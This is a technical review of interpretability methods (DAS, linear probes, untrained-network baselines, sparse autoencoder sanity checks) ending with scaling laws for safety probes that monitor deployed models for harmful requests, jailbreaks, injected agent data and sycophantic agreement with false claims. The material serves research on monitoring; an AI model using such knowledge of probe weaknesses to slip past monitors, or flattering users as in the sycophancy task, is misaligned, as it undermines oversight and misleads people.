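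This is possible because an intervention along a direction can give the activation a value that neither sentence would produce. Suppose singular and plural sentences differ by 3 units along a number axis and not at all along a second axis, which strongly affects the output. Replacing the whole activation moves it 3 units along the number axis. An intervention along the diagonal between the axes moves it 1.5 units along each. The movement along the second axis is unrelated to number, but DAS will favour it if it makes the desired word more likely.

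DAS can score highly even on a task the model fails, as one licensing task shows. After "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has", the next word should be "ever", but if the sentence starts with "The consultant" instead, it should be "never". The 14M model gets only 38% of these cases right, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the whole activation has an effect of only 0.10, while DAS reaches 5.50.

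Much of this advantage disappears when the methods are scored by selectivity. DAS's selectivity peaks at 3.96 in the 410M model and falls to 2.48 in the 6.9B model. Subtracting selectivity from the raw effect gives a minimum for DAS's effect with "dog" and "give" at its best positions. That minimum is 2.1 in the 14M model (53% of the raw effect) and 7.5 in the 6.9B model (75%). The increase may be due to width, since DAS can adjust 128 numbers in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest. That would fit Wu and colleagues' expectation that chance structure is more common in very large models. DAS also has an effect in the 1B model before any training.

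The ranking of the three methods by selectivity depends on model size. In the 31M model, DAS is the most selective, followed by the probe and then difference-in-means. The probe is more selective than DAS from 160M parameters upwards, and difference-in-means is more selective than DAS from 1.4B upwards. In the 6.9B model, the probe ranks first and DAS last.

### When selectivity exceeds the effect

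The probe's selectivity is higher than its raw effect at every size. Because selectivity is calculated by subtracting the control effect from the raw effect, the control effect must be negative somewhere, meaning that the intervention moves the odds between "dog" and "give" in the wrong direction.

The clearest case is a task in which "What the young man did was" should be followed by a verb such as "make", and "What the young man ate was" by a word such as "for". In the 160M model, the probe has an effect of 6.08 on this task and a selectivity of 11.12, so the control effect at the chosen positions must average −5 or lower. A likely explanation is that "give", which is meant to be an arbitrary label, is a verb and can follow "did was" as naturally as "make" can. If the control task pairs the "did was" sentences with "dog", an intervention that works on the real task will make "give" more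 likely and count as a failure on the control task.

For every method except DAS, swapping the two labels would exactly reverse the sign of the control effect, because the direction would stay the same. Averaged over both assignments, the control effect would be zero, and selectivity would equal the raw effect. Part of the probe's selectivity therefore comes from the arbitrary choice of which label went with which class. In the 6.9B model, the probe's average selectivity exceeds its average effect only because of the task above and a longer version of it. Without those two tasks, its average selectivity is 3.31 and its average effect is 3.35.

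A more cautious comparison sets the selectivity of DAS against the raw effects of the other methods. The probe then scores higher than DAS at 160M (3.13 to 2.93), lower at 410M (3.69 to 3.96) and higher in all the larger models. Difference-in-means still overtakes DAS at 1.4B (3.06 to 2.99). The order still changes with size, but the size at which the probe overtakes DAS is less certain. The selectivity of DAS might also change if the labels were exchanged, which Arora and colleagues did not test.

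### How the choice of tasks affects the ranking

The averages combine tasks on which the methods behave very differently. On all six tasks that depend on the subject's number, the probe is more selective than DAS at every size, including 14M, so the change in ranking seen in the averages does not occur. In the agreement task with a prepositional phrase, for example, the probe's selectivity in the 14M model is 4.66 and DAS's is 2.62.

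In the 6.9B model, DAS is still more selective than the probe on nine of the ten tasks about garden paths and gross syntactic state. In most of these tasks, the two sentences differ by an added word or comma, not by the form of a single word. But on the two tasks with "ever" and "never", DAS is much less selective than the probe in the same model (0.7 and 1.0, compared with 6.4 and 7.3), although its effects are larger (14.0 and 15.1, compared with 6.1 and 6.8).

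The 14M model scores below 60% on 15 of the 29 tasks, where guessing would give 50%, while the 6.9B model does so on only three. Much of the average for the smallest models therefore reflects how a method performs on tasks the model has hardly learned. Very small gaps between methods also mean little, because there is only one trained model per size. At 70M, DAS and the probe are effectively tied, at 2.87 and 2.86.

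### Tuning depends on width

The wider the model, the stronger the penalty on a probe's weights that works best. The full search results for the three smallest models show how much the choice of penalty strength can affect a trend.

| Penalty strength | 14M (width 128) | 31M (width 256) | 70M (width 512) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 2.03 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.22 | 2.08 |
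| 100 | 1.15 | 2.26 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.07 | 2.11 | 2.70 |
| 10,000 | 1.05 | 1.90 | 2.57 |

With the best strength for each model, the probe's effect rises by almost a fifth between the 31M and 70M models, from 2.26 to 2.70. With the strength fixed at 1, it falls from 2.03 to 1.87, which might lead a researcher to conclude that grammatical features become harder to isolate as models grow. Both comparisons use the same models and training data.

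Arora and colleagues do not explain why the penalty increases the causal effect, although they note that Hewitt and Liang found it can also increase selectivity. The reason may lie in the geometry of the intervention, which moves an activation only as far as the two sentences differ along the chosen direction. A probe without a penalty can separate the classes using small but consistent differences, and swapping such small values barely changes the activation. As the penalty gets stronger, the probe's direction approaches difference-in-means, which points to where the classes are furthest apart on average. In the 14M model, the probe with the strongest penalty scores 1.05 and difference-in-means scores 1.04. LDA instead favours directions in which activations vary little, which may be why it does hardly better than a random vector.

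DAS has a similar problem with its learning rate. At 0.001, the rate Wu and colleagues suggested, it reaches 1.63 in the 14M model and 5.57 in the 70M model. At 0.005, it reaches 3.91 and 7.55. The lower rate would make the effect appear to grow 3.4-fold between these sizes instead of 1.9-fold, because 100 steps at that rate are not enough for DAS to find a good direction in the smallest model.

Arora and colleagues did not fully tune hyperparameters for the six larger models. They kept the DAS learning rate at 0.005, tried two penalty strengths for the probe, and reported the better result. The strengths were 10,000 and 100,000 for both the 160M and 410M models, 100,000 and 1 million for the 1B to 2.8B models, and 1 million and 10 million for the 6.9B model.

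In five of the six larger models, the probe trained with the weaker penalty had the greater effect. An even weaker penalty might have worked better still, so the probe's scores could be too low. Tuning may partly explain the drop in its effect from 3.72 at 2.8B to 3.42 at 6.9B. But choosing the better of two probes by their test scores slightly favours the probe over methods that were tried only once. This matters most at 160M, where the probe first appears more selective than DAS. Its selectivity there is 3.27 with the weaker penalty and 2.75 with the stronger one, compared with 2.93 for DAS. In the 410M model, the reported effect comes from one probe and the reported selectivity from the other.

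Arora and colleagues also changed the numerical precision with model size, using 32 bits per number for models up to 410M parameters and 16 bits for larger ones. They used a different 16-bit format for the 1B model than for the other larger models, and did not measure whether these differences affect the scores.

### Later benchmarks

Benchmarks since CausalGym use newer models, but those that compare several sizes do not repeat its selectivity test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It covers GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It compares DAS with swapping the full activation and with masking, which learns which entries of the activation to swap. It also applies masking to principal components and sparse autoencoder features, but does not include linear probes or difference-in-means.

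The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the model gives the answer that a hypothesised algorithm predicts. In a multiple-choice task, the algorithm first finds the correct option's position, then looks up its letter. If an intervention swaps only the position, the model should give the letter at the new position in the original question. The table shows results for the position variable, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

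| Method | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 78% (100%) | 77% (93%) | 77% (91%) |
| Masking of single entries | 60% (99%) | 63% (84%) | 66% (73%) |
| Full activation | 49% (99%) | 44% (77%) | 46% (68%) |

DAS has the highest average in all three models. Its accuracy averaged over layers hardly changes between models, but its accuracy in the best layer falls from 100% to 91%. Whether there is a trend therefore depends on which summary a researcher chooses. Even a real trend would be hard to attribute to size, because the models come from three different developers.

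*MIB* has no control with arbitrary labels, but some of its tasks test specificity in another way. One asks for a city's country, continent or language, and half of the interventions should leave the answer unchanged because they target an attribute the question doesn't ask about. For the continent, DAS averages 75% in both Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 48% and 53% for a full swap. DAS trains on both kinds of case here, whereas in CausalGym it trains only on examples where the output should change. The training examples, as well as the method, may therefore contribute to its low selectivity in CausalGym. On the carried digit in two-digit addition, DAS averages 31% in Gemma-2 2B and masking reaches 33%, but Mueller and colleagues describe all the results there as being at chance.

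*AxBench* (2025) compares the post-trained versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. It measures how well a probe detects each of 500 concepts, with 144 training examples per concept. The average AUROC is 0.940 and 0.946 at two layers of the 2B model, and 0.933 and 0.942 at two layers of the 9B model. Detection is almost equally good at both sizes, but these figures don't measure whether the directions affect the output.

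In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) used CausalGym's tasks to test a method that needs no probe on Pythia-70M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At the last layer, the method subtracts the unwanted word's output vector from the wanted word's and moves the activation in the resulting direction. In both models, it scored higher than earlier methods on a measure that combines completeness (how fully the target property changes) with selectivity. But selectivity here means leaving unrelated properties of the sentence unchanged, so these scores are not comparable with those of Arora and colleagues. Khorasani and colleagues' method works for any two words, including "dog" and "give", so it would probably do poorly on CausalGym's control task.

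## Testing methods on networks that have not been trained

Researchers can check a method by running it on an untrained network, whose parameters are random. The labels stay the same, unlike in a control task, which changes the labels and keeps the model. An untrained network has learned nothing, so whatever the method finds in it comes from the input text, the architecture or the method itself. If a probe identifies the number of a noun with 95% accuracy in a trained model and 90% in an untrained one, the 95% is weak evidence of learning, because most of that accuracy was available before the model was trained.

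High scores on untrained networks are common because random layers do not erase their input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a transformer with random parameters almost surely gives different inputs different activations at every layer, if rounding errors are ignored. A flexible enough method could therefore recover any property of the text from such a network.

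Researchers can report the trained and untrained scores side by side or subtract the untrained score from the trained one. Researchers who subtract assume that training only adds to a score, but training can also make information harder to extract. A trained model may then score below its untrained counterpart, giving a negative difference even though the model has learned a lot.

### Four baselines and what they control for

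Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models with four altered versions.

| Baseline | Parameters of the layers | Vectors for the tokens | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | The model's own starting values | Random, but fixed for each token | The text and the architecture |
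| Re-randomised with embeddings | New random values with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, but fixed for each token | The same, plus the overall scale of the trained parameters |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | As above | Trained | The same, plus what the trained embeddings contribute |
| Noise inputs | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence | Scores that the method gives to activations unrelated to the text |

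Pythia's step-0 networks are easy to use because the files are public, but they differ from the finished models in scale as well as in what they have learned, since the scale of a model's parameters can change a lot during training. Re-randomising the finished model's parameters keeps their scale, and in Heap and colleagues' experiments the re-randomised networks resembled the trained models more closely than the step-0 networks did. Re-randomising also gives models of every size the same kind of random values, whereas the kind reportedly varies between sizes in the step-0 files.

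Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing only the layers above them makes the baseline stricter. Trained embeddings already place similar words close together, so a probe may succeed even when the layers above are random. If a probe does as well on this baseline as on the full model, the trained layers add nothing that the probe can detect.

The noise baseline differs from the others because its layers are trained and only its input is meaningless. Each word gets a different vector every time it appears, so the activations have no stable relation to the text, and a method that scores well on them would score well on almost any activations.

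### Searching for directions in random networks

DAS can have an effect in Pythia-1B at step 0, as Arora and colleagues found, because even random layers pass a change in the activation on to the output. Some directions will therefore raise the probability of one word relative to another, and with 2,048 entries to adjust, DAS is flexible enough to find one.

Wu and colleagues examined a random network in more detail. They mainly studied Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They gave it a price range and an amount, and asked it to answer "yes" only if the amount fell within the range. One hypothesis was that Alpaca first checks whether the amount is above the lower limit. The best alignment with this hypothesis had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%.

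They then repeated the search on the first layer of a LLaMA network with random parameters. IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token position. The highest score was only slightly above the 66% that comes from always giving the more common answer. At the positions that scored close to 66%, the direction made "yes" and "no" more likely than other words but did not distinguish between them.

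The two networks differed much more clearly when the inputs changed. In Alpaca, an alignment fitted on one price range reached 95% on another. Alignments for a related hypothesis that also includes the upper limit still reached 83% when the researchers put irrelevant text before the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". The alignment from the random network fell to 0% on all of these checks. It also fell to 0% in a second random network with a different seed, so it depended on the particular random parameters it was fitted to.

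Another check is to replace the learned rotation with a random one in the trained model. When Wu and colleagues did this, IIA at one of Alpaca's best positions dropped from 83% to 53%. This comparison shows how much the search contributes in a trained model, but not whether the same search would also succeed in an untrained one.

### More flexible maps

Because some properties may not lie along the straight directions that DAS looks for, a researcher might want a method that can follow a curve. Sutter and colleagues tested what such a method finds. They used an alignment map, written φ, which turns an activation into a new list of numbers of the same length and can also turn the list back into an activation. The intervention has three steps:

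1. Apply φ to the activations from both inputs.
2. Replace some chosen entries of the first list with the matching entries of the second.
3. Apply the reverse of φ and let the network continue from the result.

The simplest map leaves the activation as it is, so the intervention swaps individual neurons. A linear map rotates or reflects the activation first, as in ordinary DAS. The non-linear maps are reversible neural networks, made more flexible by adding layers.

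Their language-model task was to predict a name. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, as its one internal variable, and then outputs the other person's name. Swapping this variable between two sentences with different givers should make the network switch names. Sutter and colleagues intervened at the middle layer and swapped half of the entries (512 of 1,024 in Pythia-410M). They compared only the first tokens of the two names, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

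Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models at 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M, and only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps reached perfect or nearly perfect IIA on the untrained versions of all four. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which cannot do the task. These two models scored lower after training than before it, so subtracting the untrained score would give a negative result. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models' activations become confined to a narrow range of directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to use.

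The 410M model begins to solve the task at around step 3,000. How closely the IIA follows this depends on the map:

| Map | IIA during the training of Pythia-410M |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including step 0 |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Mostly the same, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches perfect alignment later in training |
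| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's accuracy and comes close to perfect only at the end |

A researcher could therefore date this algorithm's appearance anywhere from the first checkpoint to the last by choosing a different map. The linear curve looks the most believable because it follows the model's behaviour. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even the linear map was doing part of the task. IIA also partly depends on accuracy by construction, since a model that cannot choose between the names will often give the wrong one after an intervention too.

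The untrained baseline also needs careful fitting. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to untrained Pythia-31M, the loss stayed flat between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. Someone who stopped their run of about 7,800 steps at step 6,000 would have concluded that no alignment existed in the untrained network, and might have taken the trained model's score as evidence of learning. The fits for 31M and 70M also needed 64-bit precision and a higher learning rate to converge.

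Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the 410M model. The main result held in most cases, but the run with seed 4 never learned the task, and the run with seed 3 learned it without yielding a good alignment. They suspect that they had not tuned the map well enough for seed 3. The model itself may also have been unusual, because seeds 3 and 4 are the two runs in which van der Wal and colleagues found sudden jumps in loss.

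### Why a perfect alignment can exist for any algorithm

These experiments accompany a theorem. Sutter and colleagues proved that for any algorithm and any network there is a map that aligns them perfectly, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as texts of finite length do.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
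- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation would lead the rest of the network to that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation, an arbitrarily complex map can identify the input from the activation, compute the value of the hypothesised variable and write it into a chosen entry. After the swap, the map can read the new value, compute the answer that the algorithm would give, and return an activation that leads the network to that answer. The map is then running the algorithm, and the network only turns the final activation into a word.

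The theorem's last assumption excludes untrained networks because they do not solve the task. The theorem therefore does not predict the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models, which are experimental findings.

Even if a map exists, it may be impossible to find from a limited set of examples, or it may fail on new ones, as Sutter and colleagues point out. They trained a small network to compare two pairs of vectors, then tested the hypothesis that it simply stores the first vector. A non-linear map trained on 1,000 examples reached an IIA above 99% on those examples. When trained on 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55%, even on its training data, so the map had memorised the small set and could not do the same for the large one.

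The same issue affects the name task. In the main experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map no longer found an alignment in untrained Pythia-410M. It still found a perfect alignment in the trained model, where the linear map did reasonably well. This is the best evidence that a strict test on new words can separate learned structure from the flexibility of the map. But it comes from one model and one task, and a map trained on many more names might also learn a rule that works for new ones.

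Sutter and colleagues also tested the maps on networks whose algorithm they knew. The formula "(A and B) or (B and C)" has the same value as "B and (A or C)", but the two versions have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one small network to follow the first version and another to follow the second. Linear maps gave almost perfect IIA for the version that each network used, but only about 75% and 65% for the other version. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA for both versions in both networks. This supports using linear maps, but the test was easy for them because the training method had placed each intermediate value in its own set of neurons.

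Later work also looks more closely at which interventions succeed. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) discard inputs that the model gets wrong, then search for groups of the remaining inputs within which nearly every swap works. Discarding wrong answers rules out cases like the 31M model, but it doesn't address the theorem, which already assumes that the network answers correctly.

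Scores within groups can differ greatly from the overall score. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so these high scores are weak evidence that the method found the language. An untrained baseline is more informative when it counts only swaps that should change the answer.

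### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) store the directions they learn as entries in a dictionary. To judge whether the entries are meaningful, researchers often have a language model describe the text that activates an entry, then score how well the description predicts where else the entry is active. Heap and colleagues checked this score using untrained versions of Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters.

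They trained SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of text for each. The dictionaries were 64 times as large as the model's width, with 32 entries active per token. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 entries sampled from each SAE. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marks showed where the entry was active. The score is AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5.

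In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the randomised versions overlapped, while those for noise inputs were close to chance. In Pythia-70M, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference between trained and random networks. A researcher who ran this check only on a small model could therefore wrongly assume that the score also distinguishes trained from random networks at larger sizes.

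The narrowing may come from the dictionaries as much as from the models. Each dictionary is 64 times as wide as its model, so it has about 33,000 entries for the 70M model and 262,000 for the 6.9B model. Heap and colleagues suggest that entries in larger dictionaries are more specific and so easier to describe. Scores rose with model size for every version except the one with noise inputs.

A random network can score well because SAE entries that respond to a single word are easy to describe. In the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, for example, one entry at layer 12 is active on the word "trainers", and one at layer 4 is active on the word "papers". Each token has a fixed vector, and the random layers preserve enough of it for the SAE to give the token its own entry. These entries represent only the identity of the word.

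Random layers may also produce structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks and trained SAEs on the results. Data built from a few active features were much easier to describe sparsely than random noise, but the difference almost disappeared after both passed through a random network. They leave open whether this effect or the structure of the text matters more in a full transformer.

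#### Telling the entries apart

The explanation score hides a difference that a simple count of tokens reveals. For each entry, Heap and colleagues calculated the share *p* of its total activation that falls on each distinct token, and from these shares the entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

An entry that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers respond more to meaning than to single words. It tended to stay low in the randomised versions. It was high throughout with noise inputs, because the entries were active on unrelated tokens.

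High entropy alone is therefore not a sign of learning. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, entries with higher entropy tended to have worse explanation scores. The trained model also had entries with both high entropy and high explanation scores, which were active on many different tokens and still had an accurate description. Counting such entries would be a better test than averaging explanation scores, although Heap and colleagues caution that entropy does not measure abstractness directly.

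The explanation score also changed little with the quality of the dictionary. In Pythia-1B, an SAE with four active entries and a dictionary only twice the model's width was clearly worse at reproducing the activations, but its explanation scores were similar.

Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. They tested one model family on ordinary text, where many words are informative by themselves. They also cite earlier experiments on chess-playing transformers, in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once does not correspond to a single token, so an SAE cannot find it just by detecting individual tokens.

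### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Comparing trained and random transformers tests whether a score depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the score depends on what the sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned. An SAE's encoder determines which entries are active, and its decoder holds the direction for each entry. The researchers kept the language model intact and either froze the encoder or decoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

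The table gives results at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for one common SAE design, with about 160 of 73,728 entries active per token. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reproduces the activations. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the most relevant entry, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score is higher when an edit changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing other facts.

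| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder limited to small changes | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of entries were 88% accurate for the SAE with the limited decoder and 90% accurate for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that current tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

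The second conclusion is better supported than the first. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so some of the differences that were not significant may also be real. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of entries had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate.

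The baseline that scores closest to a fully trained SAE is also the least random. Its encoder is fully trained, and each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. These drops are modest, so their criticism of the tests still holds, but this baseline does not represent an SAE that has learned nothing.

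The editing score also needs its own baseline. It averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, which is only slightly better. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and every frozen version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These scores are too close to 0.5 to show whether training the SAE helped.

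Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data for which they knew the true features. They built activations with 100 entries from 3,200 feature directions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK, which Heap and colleagues also used, fixes the number of active entries for every token. It did not keep its advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the fully trained one.

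### Choosing a baseline and deciding when to stop

Each method needs a different baseline because each can succeed without learned structure in a different way. The following rules are inferences from these experiments, and the field has no agreed standard.

| Method | Baseline to run | Result that should stop the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or difference-in-means, used to read a property | Random layers, both with and without the trained embeddings | The score is as high with trained embeddings and random layers as in the full model |
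| DAS or another fitted intervention | The same search, with the same tuning, on several untrained networks; then a test on new words and prompts | The untrained networks do as well on the new inputs, or the trained model falls to chance on them |
| Descriptions of SAE entries | SAEs trained on re-randomised networks and on noise inputs | The scores are similar and the trained model has no extra entries that combine high entropy with accurate descriptions |
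| Probing or editing with SAE entries | SAEs with a frozen encoder or decoder, on the trained model | The fully trained SAE is no better than the frozen ones by more than the variation between seeds |

A researcher who stops here gives up the claim that the score reflects something the model learned. The model may still have learned the property, and a stricter method or a harder task could reveal it. For example, reading grammatical number at the verb's position is harder than reading it at the noun. This harder task also needs an untrained baseline, because random attention mixes earlier tokens into later positions.

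Researchers should run the baseline at every model size they compare, because the untrained score can change with size as much as the trained one. This is practical even for large models, because generating random parameters takes almost no compute, and the only substantial computation is running the method on them.

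## How probe accuracy depends on model size and the number of labels

Early studies of Meta's Llama-2 models suggested that linear probes work better in larger models. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) trained probes on base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to predict where a named place is or when something happened, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) concluded that language models represent the truth of statements linearly "at scale". Neither study could establish how quickly accuracy improves with size or how many labelled examples a probe needs, because each covered only a few sizes from one model family.

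In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how probe accuracy depends on model size and the number of labels. Developers use probes to monitor deployed models for harmful requests, and every new model needs a new probe. Wu and Wei therefore asked whether results from small models can predict how well a probe will work on a larger one.

### Six tasks and two kinds of probe

Wu and Wei probed 20 base models, seven of them Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and the other 13 from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 families. They trained probes for each model and task on ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to 1 million.

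Publicly available safety datasets were too easy for this purpose. On each of the 14 that Wu and Wei could check, a classifier based only on which words appeared in the text had an AUROC of at least 0.70. On seven of them, a probe trained on 32 labels reached 0.90. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that determine the label.

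The truth task, for example, pairs "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", which is true, with the same sentence about the Marine Corps, which is false. The false answer is always correct for someone or something else, so the answer alone is weak evidence of whether the sentence is true. The task covers 37 kinds of fact, and the kinds in the test set do not appear in training.

In the sycophancy task, an assistant agrees with a user's claim, and the probe must detect whether the claim is false. In the policy task, the probe must detect whether a text violates a particular rule. In the other three tasks, the probe must detect whether a request is harmful. The request appears alone in one task, inside a jailbreak (text meant to make a model drop its restrictions) in another, and inside data that an AI agent reads in the third.

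The simpler of the two probes reads one layer at the last token. The other, which Wu and Wei call CC++, reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores across tokens and takes the highest. In Qwen2.5-7B, the simpler probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352. Wu and Wei tuned the penalty on the weights separately for each model.

### Error with a million labels

Their score is probe error, or 1 minus AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on the truth task was 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.056 in the largest. A power law fits all seven sizes:

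E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and 0.15 is the predicted error for a model with 1 billion parameters. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. The errors of all seven models are within 0.012 of this curve. Wu and Wei call E(N) the error floor because adding labels barely reduces the error further.

They repeated each measurement three times with different training examples for the probe, but each language model comes from a single training run. The 7B and 32B models lie above the curve, and these results cannot show whether that is due to chance or to something about those sizes.

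### Fewer labels

A second law describes how the error approaches the floor as the number of labels, D, increases:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, B is 3,400. The term 0.5 − E(N) is the distance between chance and the floor, and the fraction after it is the share of that distance that remains. With no labels, the fraction is 1. It falls to one half when D equals B/√N, so the law implies that a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get halfway from chance to the floor.

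With 1,000 labels, the law predicts a useful probe for the 72B model and a poor one for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B has 7.6 billion parameters, so its floor is 0.096. D√N is about 2,760, so the fraction is 3,400 / 6,160, or 0.55, and the predicted error is 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.55, or about 0.32. The 72B model has a floor of 0.058 and a fraction of 0.29, so its predicted error is about 0.18.

The table compares the law's half-way counts with those that Wu and Wei fitted to each model's own results. The last two columns give the number of labels each model needed to reach a given error.

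| Qwen2.5 model | Half-way count, own results | Half-way count, law | Labels for an error of 0.20 | Labels for an error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,200 | 4,900 | 310,000 | Not reached |
| 1.5B | 2,000 | 2,700 | 11,000 | Not reached |
| 3B | 980 | 1,900 | 3,100 | Not reached |
| 7B | 2,100 | 1,200 | 6,200 | Not reached |
| 14B | 850 | 880 | 2,100 | 17,000 |
| 32B | 1,400 | 590 | 4,700 | 9,900 |
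| 72B | 240 | 400 | 480 | 2,900 |

The half-way count fell 34-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the law predicts a 12-fold drop. The fall was also uneven, as the 32B model needed more labels than the 3B model to get halfway. The law is off by a factor of up to 2.3 for individual models. If the worked example uses each model's own half-way count, the errors become 0.37 for the 7B model and 0.14 for the 72B model, so the law understates the difference between them.

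The law's exponent of 0.5 on N is a compromise across model families. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent separately for each family, it ranged from 0.11 in Ministral-3 to 0.64 in Qwen3.5. Across all five families, the law's typical error was 0.023, and leaving model size out of the label term raised it only to 0.033. The evidence that larger models have a lower floor is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate at which the number of labels needed falls with model size.

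The apparent benefit of model size also depends on the probe. With 32 labels on the 72B model, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC was higher by 0.08 on the 0.5B model and by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. Because the all-layer probe recovers more from small models, the gap between sizes looks smaller with it. Each doubling of model size multiplies its error by 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the last-token probe.

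### Differences between families and tasks

With a million labels, error fell with size in every family, but at different rates. These are the truth results:

| Family | Sizes tested | Error after each doubling, all-layer probe | Error after each doubling, last-token probe | Half-way count at 8B, all-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | × 0.76 | × 0.72 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, from E2B to 31B | × 0.79 | × 0.73 | 440 |
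| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | × 0.86 | × 0.82 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2, 7B and 32B | × 0.89 | × 0.82 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | × 0.93 | × 0.96 | 510 |

At 8 billion parameters, a model from the Qwen2.5 family would need more than eight times as many labels to get halfway as one from the Qwen3.5 family. According to the label law, the Qwen2.5 model would have to be roughly 70 times larger to need as few labels.

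The rates for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are uncertain because they are based on only two and three model sizes, respectively. Wu and Wei checked this by fitting their law to groups of Qwen2.5 models of neighbouring sizes. For pairs, the exponent ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, where a negative exponent means the larger model had the higher error. The estimate became stable only when the largest model in a group had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

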